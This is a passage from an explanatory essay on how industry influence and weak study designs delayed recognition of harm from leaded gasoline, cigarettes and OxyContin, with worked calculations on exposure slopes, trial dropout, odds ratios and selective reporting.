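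One man's results aren't conclusive. Gross thought food, not air, explained the changes in NK and the three other men with low exposures. DH, another of the four, had about twice NK's exposure and his blood lead did not rise, though it started higher, at 30. In the 29 periods below 10 µg/m³, blood lead correlated weakly with lead in both air (0.32) and food (0.35). The volunteers ate whatever they liked, and the lead in their meals varied so much from day to day that it could easily hide the effect of breathing air like that in a city street.

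Griffin and colleagues (1975) ran an experiment much better suited to the question. Their volunteers breathed air containing lead for 23 hours a day, at concentrations much closer to those in cities. ACGIH's *Lead and Inorganic Compounds* (2001), a review by an American association that recommends workplace limits, reports that blood lead rose from 20 to 27 in men who breathed 3.2 µg/m³ for three months, and from 20 to 37 at 10.9 µg/m³. Other accounts compare these results with a level of about 15 in men who breathed no added lead.

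The choice of starting level changes the size of the rise but not the conclusion. With a starting level of 20, the slopes are about 2.2 at the lower concentration and 1.6 at the higher one, roughly three to four times the figure from Kehoe's data, and with a starting level of 15 they are steeper. Even at a slope of 1.6, it would take only about 9 µg/m³, not 26, to raise someone from 25 to 40.

In Griffin's experiment, researchers measured the air that each person breathed. This answered an objection Gross had made to two studies of the general population, which had found slopes of 1.0 and 1.3 without taking that measurement. Part of the difference between Griffin's results and Kehoe's is probably biological, because blood lead rises less steeply as concentrations increase. ACGIH gives a typical slope of 1.64 for experiments with clean surroundings and low exposures, but only 0.03 to 0.19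 for workplace studies. Kehoe's higher doses were relevant to factory workers, but a straight line based mostly on those doses underestimated the effect on everyone else.

Griffin and colleagues also measured something Kehoe's doctors had not looked for, the activity of an enzyme that the body needs to make the red pigment in blood. It fell by 20% at the lower concentration and, by the fourth week, by 47% at the higher one. This showed that lead was affecting the body's chemistry at levels far below Kehoe's threshold, though it did not mean that the men were ill. ACGIH notes that outright anaemia does not appear below a blood lead of 80.

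### Machine-measured tar

The insensitive test for cigarettes used a smoking machine. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, used one to rate brands for tar, the sticky residue that contains many of the carcinogens in smoke. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. Technicians then weighed the tar left behind.

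Cigarette makers could get a lower tar rating by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted each puff. If half of each 35-millilitre puff was air, the machine drew only 17.5 millilitres of smoke, and the cigarette got about half the tar rating of an otherwise identical one without holes.

But people smoke largely to get nicotine, and they can adjust how they smoke until they get enough. A smoker might cover half the holes with fingers or lips, so that only a quarter of the puff is air, and take a larger puff of 47 millilitres. That delivers about 35 millilitres of smoke, as much as the machine drew from the cigarette without holes. The smoker could also take more puffs. Researchers who measured nicotine's breakdown products in smokers' blood found that people who smoked low-rated brands had taken in about as much nicotine as other smokers. These people would have inhaled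 tar along with the nicotine.

There was a good case for using a machine, because people smoke in different ways and a fair comparison between brands requires treating every cigarette alike. The FTC adopted the method and never claimed it measured what an individual smoker would inhale. Many public health experts hoped at first that cigarettes with less tar would save lives. But the companies promoted the low ratings to worried smokers as a reason to switch brands instead of quitting. Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had long known how smokers compensated. The FTC withdrew its approval of the ratings in 2008.

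### The Roth trial

Purdue's osteoarthritis trial could miss harm because it was too short and because of how the researchers recorded problems. *Around-the-clock, controlled-release oxycodone therapy for osteoarthritis-related pain* (Roth, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2000) compared OxyContin with a placebo in 133 patients for only two weeks. That could show whether the drug relieved pain at first, but not whether the relief would last or how many patients would become addicted.

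After that, 106 patients took OxyContin in a longer phase. Only 58 completed six months and 15 completed eighteen, although continuing after six months was optional. Roth and colleagues reported that pain remained stable during long-term treatment. But patients who felt worse or could not bear the side effects were more likely to leave, so the results increasingly came from people the drug suited. This phase also had no placebo group, so there was no way to know how those people would have felt without the drug.

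Family doctors received a simpler account from Apgar, who wrote in *Tips from Other Journals*, a summary of new research, that there had been "no clinically significant safety concerns" in the long-term phase.

The article claimed that patients had no withdrawal syndrome during their breaks from the drug, but the researchers counted only cases that someone had reported as an adverse event under that name. A patient might feel sweaty, restless and sick during a break without anyone calling it withdrawal. Purdue later found the 11 possible cases by going through the comments in the patients' records.

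On 29 July 2026, eight doctors and researchers asked the journal to retract the article, or to issue a formal correction if it would not. Their letter, Kolodny (2026), relies largely on the facts that Purdue admitted in 2007. One is that around the time of publication, the company's medical department was receiving calls from patients who could not stop OxyContin without withdrawal symptoms, including at least three calls in two days. The signatories also wrote that other publications have cited the article hundreds of times and that at least two clinical guidelines refer to it.

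Roy Fleischmann, one of the article's authors, signed the letter, as did Barry Bockow, whose name matches one on the author list. The journal replied on 4 August that it could not go ahead unless all the surviving authors agreed. Retraction Watch quotes one man who changed his mind and decided against retraction because the article discusses the possibility of dependence. That discussion is a reason to doubt that the authors meant to hide the risk, but it is general and does not correct the specific advice that patients on lower doses could stop without tapering. A doctor who followed that advice could still harm a patient.

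### Selecting patients who tolerate the drug

Later studies gave some patients opioids for much longer, but often enrolled people who had already done well on them. *Long-term use of controlled-release oxycodone for noncancer pain* followed 233 patients from earlier oxycodone trials who still needed an opioid. By the end, 39 had taken the drug for at least three years. The study was useful for understanding patients who stay on oxycodone, but it could not show what happens to a typical patient who starts it, because people who had already stopped taking the drug were unlikely to be included.

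A design called enriched enrolment builds the same selection into a randomised trial. All patients first take the drug during a run-in period, and those who cannot tolerate it or get no relief from it leave the trial. The researchers then randomly assign the remaining patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

Suppose 100 people begin such a trial. During the run-in, 25 stop because of side effects and 15 because the drug does not help. Of the remaining 60, half continue the drug and half switch to placebo. In the drug group, 3 of the 30 later stop because of side effects and 21 have good pain relief. In the placebo group, 12 have good relief.

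In the randomised comparison, only 10% of patients on the drug stopped because of side effects and 70% did well, but these percentages cover only the 60 of the original 100 patients who got through the run-in. A patient deciding whether to start faces much worse odds. If all 60 had continued the drug, about 6 would have stopped because of side effects. Adding the 25 who left earlier brings the total to about 31 of the original 100, and only 42 would have done well. The drug's 30-point advantage over placebo among the 60 amounts to 18 extra successes for every 100 people who started.

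Patients who switch to placebo in these opioid trials have been taking the drug for weeks, so some may go through withdrawal, which can itself cause pain. The drug may then look better than the placebo partly because stopping it makes people feel worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by lowering the dose gradually. Patients may also guess that they are on the placebo because they know how the drug felt.

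The way a trial handles dropouts can hide problems even when all patients are randomised at the start. *Tapentadol prolonged-release for moderate-to-severe chronic osteoarthritis knee pain* describes a trial that assigned 990 patients to the opioid tapentadol, oxycodone or placebo for 15 weeks. The researchers replaced missing pain scores with the patient's last recorded score, so someone whose pain improved in the second week but who then quit because of vomiting could still count as having less pain at the end. The researchers would record the vomiting separately as a side effect, but the pain results would count relief that the patient could get only by continuing to take the drug.

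Drug companies have legitimate reasons to use enriched enrolment. The design resembles ordinary practice, because doctors normally stop prescribing a painkiller that makes a patient sick or does not work. It also needs fewer patients to detect a benefit, and regulators accept it. It may be the best way to find out whether people who already do well on a drug should continue taking it. A company can make the results useful to new patients as well by reporting how many people left during the run-in and why. But even a complete count of dropouts would not reveal addictions that developed after the trial ended. Independent researchers did not publish a year-long randomised comparison of opioids with other painkillers until 2018.

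## Independent measurements that overturned the reassurance

OxyContin had been on sale for 22 years when independent researchers published that year-long comparison. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for 42 years when a geochemist who had been working out the age of the earth made the first serious challenge to Robert Kehoe's idea of a normal lead level.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson dated rocks by measuring their lead isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. The minerals contained only micrograms of lead, so a little dust could ruin a result. Needleman recounts that Patterson kept finding more lead in his chemicals, soil and ice than theory predicted. Patterson built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and chemicals, where the staff wore gowns and masks. By comparison, Kehoe's laboratory was full of stray lead, which raised his readings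 even for people he regarded as unexposed.

The US Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored Clair Patterson's work, according to *Lead*, an October 1965 article in Caltech's magazine. Patterson also had a contract with the American Petroleum Institute, which he later lost.

Isotopes helped to trace where lead had come from. Lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen had the same mix of isotopes, while lead that had settled on the sea floor off California in prehistoric times had a different one.

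In his 1965 paper, Patterson criticized Kehoe's use of the word "normal" for the lead levels Kehoe usually found in people. Readers took the word to mean natural and therefore harmless. Patterson called those levels "typical" and used "natural" only for the levels people had before they contaminated their surroundings with lead.

Nobody had measured the natural amount, so he estimated it. Patterson, in *Lead Pollution*, explained that plants take up calcium more readily than heavy metals, and that animals filter out more of the heavy metals when they eat the plants. He used barium as a guide to how strongly this filtering would affect lead. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Patterson estimated that the ratio was 12,000 in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 in uncontaminated mammals. An adult's body holds roughly a kilogram of calcium, so

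natural lead ≈ 1,000 g ÷ 500,000 = 0.002 g, or 2 milligrams

Patterson put the average American's lead burden at several hundred milligrams, and in 1965 he described this as about a hundredfold increase over the natural level. He thought people absorbed 20 times as much lead from food as they naturally would, and more than 2,000 times as much from city air.

Patterson thought the natural level of lead in human blood was below 1 µg per 100 grams, and he put the average American's at 25. That average seemed comfortably below Kehoe's poisoning threshold of 80, but if Patterson was right about the natural level, the whole population had moved a long way towards poisoning.

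Patterson's argument had gaps. Lead might not behave like barium, and 25 was probably too high an average for the general public. Patterson himself cited averages of 17 for people in cities and 11 for people outside them at the Senate hearing in 1966. He had not shown that anyone was ill. Kehoe, who advised the journal to publish the paper, agreed in his letter that people had changed the chemistry of their own bodies, but thought they seemed able to adapt to the lead. Patterson believed a few thousand years was far too short for people to adapt, but neither man had tested whether ordinary levels did harm.

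Later measurements supported Patterson on lead exposure. In the snow of northern Greenland, lead was already 25 times its natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution and rose to 150 times that level over the next two centuries. Then, from about 1940, it tripled in twenty years. Human blood before industry contained an estimated 0.016 µg/dL of lead. This suggests that even an average of 16 µg/dL was a thousandfold increase, so Patterson's estimate of a hundredfold increase was probably too low.

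### Lead in children's teeth

Kehoe's experiments had included no children and no tests of reasoning. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) compared two groups of children who lived near a lead smelter. The group with an average blood lead of 48 scored 95 on the nonverbal part of an IQ test, while the group with an average of 27 scored 103. The groups did not differ in overall IQ, verbal IQ or behaviour. But a blood lead of 27 was itself high, so the comparison could have understated the harm.

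Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, wanted to study how lead exposure had affected children years earlier. Blood tests would not show past exposure, and he could not take bone samples from healthy children, so he used baby teeth, which store lead as bones do and which children shed. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that in his first trial, 69 teeth from inner-city Philadelphia averaged 51 parts per million of lead and 40 from the suburbs averaged 11.

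Between 1975 and 1978 his team collected teeth from first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), which the US Public Health Service supported, compared 58 children with high tooth lead to 100 with low tooth lead. The high-lead children did worse on IQ, speech processing and attention. The IQ difference was about four points, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. None of the 39 other variables the researchers examined explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed. Problems such as being easily distracted became more common as tooth lead rose.

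A loss of four IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but it matters across a population. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone lost four points, about 4% would. Doctors looking for cases of lead poisoning could not have seen this loss, because none of these children had the symptoms.

### The charges against Needleman

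The best-known critic of Needleman's study was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. In 1974 she had reported an association between lead and lower IQ in preschool children, but in a 1981 follow-up paper she concluded that any effect was minimal and criticised his study. She told Education Week (1992) that she had received about $60,000 a year for about six years from a research group linked to the lead industry.

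According to Needleman, the industry began funding her shortly after her 1981 paper. If so, she already held her opinion when the industry funded her, as Theodor Sterling had when tobacco lawyers funded him. This is industrial selection, the practice of funding researchers whose honestly chosen methods happen to give favourable results.

In 1990 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, spent two days examining Needleman's computer printouts as witnesses for companies in a Utah pollution case. Needleman (1992) writes in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* that a lawyer then sent their criticisms to the National Institutes of Health, which had funded some of Needleman's work. The lawyer's firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont.

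Ernhart and Scarr thought Needleman might have been biased in choosing which children to include. They also said that he had not properly controlled for other influences on IQ, and that he had run so many tests that some would show an effect by chance. About 100 children were missing from the final results. These were serious objections, because a researcher who drops children after seeing their scores can create an effect that isn't there. Needleman had refused to give the lead industry his data. His accusers said that scientists have a duty to report such suspicions, and that efforts to keep their observations secret had cut their examination short.

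At a public hearing in 1992, Needleman pointed to a computer instruction that appeared 24 times in the printouts. It excluded children with head injuries, earlier lead poisoning or a home language other than English, without anyone looking at their scores. Ernhart did not recall seeing it. Scarr told Needleman he had had the opportunity to choose cases to suit his conclusion, but added, "I don't know what you did." The university's hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

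The federal Office of Research Integrity closed the case in 1994, also without finding misconduct. The case summary in its *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) gives no names, but the details match. The published description of the study's procedures was inaccurate, and three points were misplaced on a graph that supported the hypothesis. The office backed the university's recommendation that the researcher correct the description and open the complete data to any interested scholar. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reported that investigators said Needleman had misrepresented his work in several articles.

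So Needleman had made real errors, including in how he described his methods. The best test of whether the missing children mattered was to put them back in the analysis. Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist, did so, added other variables and said the conclusions still held. Reanalyses in the 1980s by Needleman and by the EPA's own policy office had also confirmed the association. The case still took up a good deal of Needleman's research time. Goodman reports in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that Needleman said he had "no original ideas" while it was pending.

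By then the conclusion no longer depended on one study. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function* (2005) pooled seven studies that had followed a total of 1,333 children from birth or infancy. The researchers estimated that children lost 6.9 IQ points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL. Their results fit the formula

IQ points lost = 2.7 × ln(blood lead ÷ 2.4)

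where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 2.4 to 10 costs 3.9 points, but going from 20 to 30 costs only another 1.1. Each extra microgram therefore does the most damage at low levels, where Kehoe had assumed there was none.

Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the researchers had focused on whichever measure of lead had the strongest association with IQ, and that differences between families might explain part of the result. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, answered that they had agreed on this rule in advance, when Ernhart was still one of the investigators. Agreeing in advance prevents researchers from changing the rule to get the result they want, but choosing the strongest of several measures can still exaggerate an effect. An earlier review, *Environmental lead and children's intelligence*, had estimated a loss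 of 1 to 2 points when blood lead doubles from 10 to 20, but warned that poor control for other influences might be responsible. The formula gives a loss of 1.9 points for the same doubling, near the top of that range.

In 1991, twelve years after Needleman's study, the CDC lowered its level of concern for children from 25 µg/dL to 10.

### The fall in blood lead from 1976 to 1980

From 1976 to 1980, the federal government's second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey measured blood lead in a representative sample of Americans aged six months to 74 years. CDC's *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population* reported a preliminary finding that the average fell from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dL. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the full analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1983 and put the fall at 5.4 µg/dL, or 37%.

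Over the same four years, refiners used less and less lead in gasoline, partly for health reasons and partly because new cars needed unleaded fuel, since lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust. The CDC found that blood lead had fallen in both sexes and in every race and age group. Differences in season, income, region or city living among the people sampled did not explain the fall, nor did laboratory error or chance.

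The survey allows a rough check on the slope that Stanley Gross had calculated from Kehoe's experiments, 0.57 µg per 100 grams of blood for every µg/m³ of lead in the air. City air in the mid-1970s typically contained around 1 µg/m³, and the level roughly halved by 1980. The predicted fall in blood lead is therefore

0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3 µg/dL

The actual fall was about eighteen times the predicted one. Even if the air had contained 2 µg/m³ of lead and all of it had disappeared, the predicted fall in blood lead would have been only 1.1.

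Part of the reason is that the slope was too shallow for low concentrations. But that can't explain most of the gap, because even the steepest slope from Griffin's better-designed experiment, about 2.2, predicts a fall of only 1.1 for the actual change in the air.

The most likely explanation is that people also swallowed lead from gasoline. Lead from exhaust settled on soil, floors and crops, and reached people in dust and food. Small children, who put their hands in their mouths, would have swallowed more of the dust. Kehoe's volunteers breathed lead in a chamber but ate food from outside, so extra lead in the chamber air did not add lead to their meals. Gross's slope estimated the effect of breathing lead on an adult, but regulators needed to know the total effect of burning it in millions of cars.

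Blood lead kept falling as leaded gasoline disappeared. American children's average dropped from 15 µg/dL in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s, according to Needleman. National lead emissions fell from 224,100 tons in 1970 to 1,300 in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*. Some of the fall in blood lead may have had other causes, such as less lead solder in food cans, and two downward trends can match by coincidence.

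The survey soon affected policy. In 1982 the EPA was considering looser limits on lead in gasoline, but it tightened them instead. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

### Smoking and lung cancer

The decisive studies of smoking needed no special laboratory. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, working for Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council, interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 similar patients without the disease. They reported in 1950 that 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. Doll had expected road tar or car exhaust to be responsible, but he gave up smoking before the study was finished.

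In 1951 Doll and Hill asked Britain's doctors how much they smoked and then tracked deaths among them, because people who are already ill may remember their habits differently. About 40,000 doctors sent usable answers. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among men who had never smoked and 1.66 per 1,000 among those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, about 24 times as high.

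In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a larger study for the American Cancer Society, a charity. Its volunteers enrolled about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69 and followed them for 44 months. The death rate among regular cigarette smokers was 68% higher than among men who had never smoked. Heart disease accounted for about half of the extra deaths, while lung cancer, which had been the focus of the debate, accounted for only about one in seven.

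None of these studies assigned people to smoke. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be. Suppose it multiplies the risk of cancer by *r*, that a share *p*₁ of smokers and *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it, and that smoking itself does nothing. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

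(1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₁) / (1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₀)

If the gene is more common among smokers, the risk ratio it produces can never exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, the ratio of its frequency in smokers to its frequency in non-smokers, however large its effect *r* is. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. If 15% of non-smokers had it, more than 100% of smokers would need it, which is impossible. Nobody had found a gene whose frequency differed by anything close to ninefold between the two groups. The argument did not rule out a gene that was very rare among non-smokers, but such a gene would also have to explain why the risk rose with each extra pack and fell after people quit.

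Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed ten scientists, about half of them smokers, to review the evidence on smoking. He let several organisations, including the industry's Tobacco Institute, strike names from the list of candidates, and excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The companies therefore had some say over who judged them but did not control the conclusions. The committee combined seven studies covering more than a million men, found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nearly eleven times the rate of nonsmokers, and concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes the disease in men.

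The committee also mistakenly classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, which helped the companies. The Surgeon General's office did not reverse this until 1988. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, 21 years after Doll and Hill's first report.

### How many opioid patients became addicted

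Estimates of how many opioid patients became addicted depended heavily on which patients researchers studied and how carefully they looked. In 2010 a review by Meredith Noble and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found signs of addiction in only 0.27% of long-term opioid patients in the studies that reported on it. Many of those studies had excluded people with a history of addiction, and few had checked systematically for signs of addiction during treatment.

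*Rates of opioid misuse, abuse, and addiction in chronic pain* (Kevin Vowles and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 38 studies, many of them of patients in ordinary clinics. It estimated that 8% to 12% of patients were addicted and that 21% to 29% misused their drugs, for example by taking more than prescribed. Results varied widely between studies, partly because the studies defined addiction and misuse differently, so the averages are rough. But even 8% is about thirty times the Cochrane figure and far above the 1% that drug companies had promoted.

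### SPACE and OPAL

The SPACE trial tested whether opioids were worth that risk. Erin Krebs and colleagues ran it in clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which paid for it. They randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic back pain, or arthritis pain in the hip or knee, to a year of opioids or a year of other drugs such as paracetamol and ibuprofen. In both groups, doctors could adjust the dose or switch drugs until they found something that worked.

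After twelve months, pain interfered with daily life about equally in the two groups, with scores of 3.4 for opioids and 3.3 for the other drugs on a ten-point scale. Patients on opioids had slightly worse pain, at 4.0 against 3.5, and reported about twice as many side effects. Patients knew which drugs they were taking, so if they expected opioids to be stronger, that expectation should have helped the opioid group.

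SPACE was too small to compare rates of addiction reliably. It also left out people who were already taking opioids long-term, so its results can't justify taking the drugs away from those patients. The results also don't show that opioids have no effect. In 2018, Jason Busse and colleagues reviewed 96 trials and found that opioids relieved chronic pain better than a placebo, but by only about 0.7 points out of ten.

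OPAL, a publicly funded Australian trial (Jones et al., 2023), gave 347 people with recent back or neck pain either oxycodone, combined with a drug to prevent constipation, or a placebo for up to six weeks. At six weeks, average pain was 2.8 in the opioid group and 2.3 in the placebo group. A year later, 20% of the opioid group scored as at risk of misusing opioids on a questionnaire, compared with 10% of the placebo group. Slow-release tablets are not the usual choice for short-term pain, and many participants dropped out, but oxycodone probably did not help these patients through the first weeks.

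### The studies behind the 2025 labels

In 2013 the FDA ordered makers of long-acting opioids to study the risks of long-term use. The manufacturers paid for this research, but they had to answer questions the FDA chose and could not quietly drop an unwelcome result.

One study followed patients who had recently begun long-term opioid treatment. Within a year, 1% to 6% newly met the criteria for addiction, depending on the group and the interview used. About 9% had begun abusing prescription opioids, and about 22% had begun misusing them. Another study used the records of about 220,000 patients. Between 1.5% and 4% overdosed within five years, and about one in six of the first overdoses in the study was fatal.

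In July 2025 the FDA told manufacturers to add these findings to their labels, strengthen the warnings about high doses, and remove wording that could suggest opioids were suitable for indefinite use. It also required a new randomised trial of long-term benefit. The labels changed twelve years after the earlier order and almost thirty years after OxyContin's approval.

### What happened where Purdue marketed less

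When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states required doctors to write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs on three-part forms and send a copy to the state. These "triplicate" states were California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas. Purdue's market research found that doctors there disliked the forms and would be reluctant to prescribe the drug, so the company planned to market it less in those states.

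Abby Alpert, William Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared how much overdose deaths changed in the two groups of states after the launch:

effect = (change in states without the forms) − (change in states with them)

Subtracting one change from the other removes any national trend that affected both groups equally. In the years after the launch, pharmacies and hospitals in the states without the forms received more than twice as much OxyContin per person as those in triplicate states. Overdose deaths also grew much faster in the states without the forms. The researchers estimated that those states would have had about 44% fewer opioid overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had been triplicate states.

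This large effect reflects both reduced marketing and the forms themselves, which discouraged prescribing. The group is also small, at five states, and something else about them might have protected them. For example, illegal fentanyl reached the western United States later than the east, which would have kept deaths down in California and Idaho regardless of what Purdue did.

The researchers could answer some of this. The gap between the two groups opened soon after 1996, long before fentanyl became common. Indiana and Michigan had used triplicate forms but dropped them shortly before the launch, and deaths there rose as they did in states that had never used the forms. This makes it less likely that triplicate states simply had more cautious doctors. The comparison is good evidence that OxyContin's arrival caused many deaths, but the 44% is too uncertain to attribute to sales visits alone.

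### The wait for a study and the wait for a policy

In each case, some of the delay came before anyone outside the industry had done the decisive study, and some after. The EPA issued its first limits on lead in gasoline in 1973, only eight years after Patterson's paper. Catalytic converters helped by giving car makers their own reason to want unleaded fuel. With cigarettes, the delay came after good evidence was already available.

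Opioids are harder to divide this way because the CDC's response to overdose deaths came in 2016, two years before the SPACE trial's results. SPACE needed only 240 patients and existing drugs, so a manufacturer or a public agency could have run much the same trial in the 1990s.

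## Citation counts and mathematical models of a skewed literature

Few doctors or officials have time to read every study of a product. They rely on review articles, which summarise many studies, and on the sources that other writers cite. A company can therefore change what they believe by changing which results reach them, without altering any experiment. Researchers have studied this by counting publications and building mathematical models of scientific communities.

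### Reviews of passive smoking

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews on the subject. They counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its funding or taken part in activities it sponsored. Of the 39 reviews that found no harm, 29 had affiliated authors.

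| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another:

odds ratio = (29 ÷ 2) / (10 ÷ 65) ≈ 94

A ratio of 1 would mean that affiliated and unaffiliated authors reached the same conclusions equally often. Barnes and Bero got 88.4 after adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Affiliated authors found no harm in 94% of their reviews, against 13% for everyone else, so they were about seven times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times.

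The adjusted figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because so few affiliated authors found harm. If one more had done so, the raw ratio would have fallen from 94 to 61. But even the lower end of the interval is a very strong association.

The quality of a review did not predict its conclusion, so checking only for careful work would not have warned a reader. Drug research shows a similar pattern. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, cite analyses of many trials in which company-sponsored studies favoured the sponsor more often than independent ones did, although their methods were at least as good by the usual checks.

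### A five-sentence letter

In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter that Purdue later misdescribed. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four well-documented cases of addiction, or about one for every 3,000 people who received the drugs.

The letter was about patients who took opioids briefly in hospital, as Jick later stressed. It did not describe how staff had looked for addiction, and its data could not include patients who became addicted after going home. It therefore had almost no bearing on people who took OxyContin for years for chronic back pain.

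*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Pamela Leung, Erin Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) reports that 608 publications cited Porter and Jick's letter. Of these, 72.2% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 80.8% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Other letters in the journal from around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick rose considerably after OxyContin went on sale.

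Some writers claimed far more than the letter did. According to CBS News, one wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Jick said he was "essentially mortified" by what drug companies had done with his letter. The journal attached a warning to the letter in 2017.

Leung and colleagues counted how writers used the letter but did not record who paid them. Many of the 608 citations probably came from writers who had no industry money and copied the reference from an earlier article. People can make such mistakes without a motive. For example, the CBS News story about the misuse of the letter reported that nearly 40,000 patients had received opioids, more than three times the real number. Once a company gets a convenient claim into circulation, other people can do much of the repeating.

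### Tactics in eight industries

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, looked for common tactics in 68 publications about corporate influence on science. The publications covered alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, drugs and medical technology, and tobacco. They grouped the tactics into five broad strategies, 19 narrower strategies and 64 specific tactics. All eight industries used at least four of the five broad strategies. The tobacco industry used all 19 narrower strategies, and the gambling industry used ten.

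Some tactics change how much evidence there appears to be. For example, one trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so a reader could easily have taken it for six trials. Other tactics change how much evidence a regulator needs. In the 1990s the tobacco industry campaigned for a rule requiring regulators to disregard a hazard unless studies showed it more than doubled a risk. Passive smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%, so no study of it, however large, could have met that threshold.

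The review usefully catalogues these tactics but can't show how common they are. Legg and colleagues searched for studies of corporate influence, and companies that left their scientists alone are unlikely to be the subject of such studies. They also warn that a gap in their table means they found no evidence of a tactic, not that the industry never used it.

### Whether the money came first

A company can accept all of these numbers and still deny that it changed anyone's mind. It may have hired people who already agreed with it, as the tobacco lawyers did with Theodor Sterling. Barnes and Bero's odds ratio would be the same either way. Independent scientists may also have their own prejudices against tobacco companies, so the ratio can't show which group was right, and settling that required evidence about the smoke itself.

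Of all 106 reviews, 37% found no harm in passive smoking, compared with 13% of the 75 by unaffiliated authors. Someone who read all the reviews would have thought the experts were much more divided than someone who read only the unaffiliated ones would have. This is true whether the affiliated authors formed their opinions before or after they met the industry. The counts don't show how many of the 31 affiliated reviews would have existed without the industry's support.

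The evidence also comes from an unusual part of science. Holman (2021), in *What, Me Worry?*, points out that philosophers who criticise industry funding take most of their cases from research that could lead to regulation, where a company can lose money if the truth comes out. An oil company that pays geologists to look for oil, by contrast, benefits from accurate results. Economists and business researchers, who study a wider range of partnerships, mostly find that academics who work with industry publish more papers, sometimes in better journals.

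Holman thinks both groups have a partial view. The economists count papers and rank journals because nobody can check thousands of articles, but those measures would not reveal that a much-cited finding was false. Some of their own results are also less favorable to industry funding, such as the finding that researchers who had it were twice as likely to refuse to share data or methods.

### Twenty honest studies

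Models help with a question the counts can't answer: how much could a company achieve if every scientist were honest? Suppose that a product doubles the risk of an illness from 10% to 20%, and that 20 research groups each follow 20 users. On average a group will see four cases, but some will see fewer by chance. The probability of two cases or fewer, which would make the product look no worse than normal, is

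0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.21

About four of the 20 groups will therefore get a reassuring result without doing anything wrong. The company can publicise those four and ignore the rest. If those four groups found two, two, two and one cases, the total is 7 cases among 80 users, or just under 9%. Using the product would look slightly safer than not using it.

A perfectly logical reader would be misled too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells a reader to multiply the odds that the product is harmful by 0.2/0.1 for every case and by 0.8/0.9 for every user who stays well. Someone who started with even odds and saw only the four reassuring studies would end with

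(0.2/0.1)⁷ × (0.8/0.9)⁷³ ≈ 0.024

or odds of about 42 to 1 that the product was harmless. If all 20 studies together found the expected 80 cases among 400 users, the same calculation would give odds of about 50 million to 1 that it was harmful.

Larger studies would leave the company with almost nothing to publicise. If each study had 200 users, a reassuring result would require 20 or fewer cases when the average is 40, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

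### Selective reporting in a network of scientists

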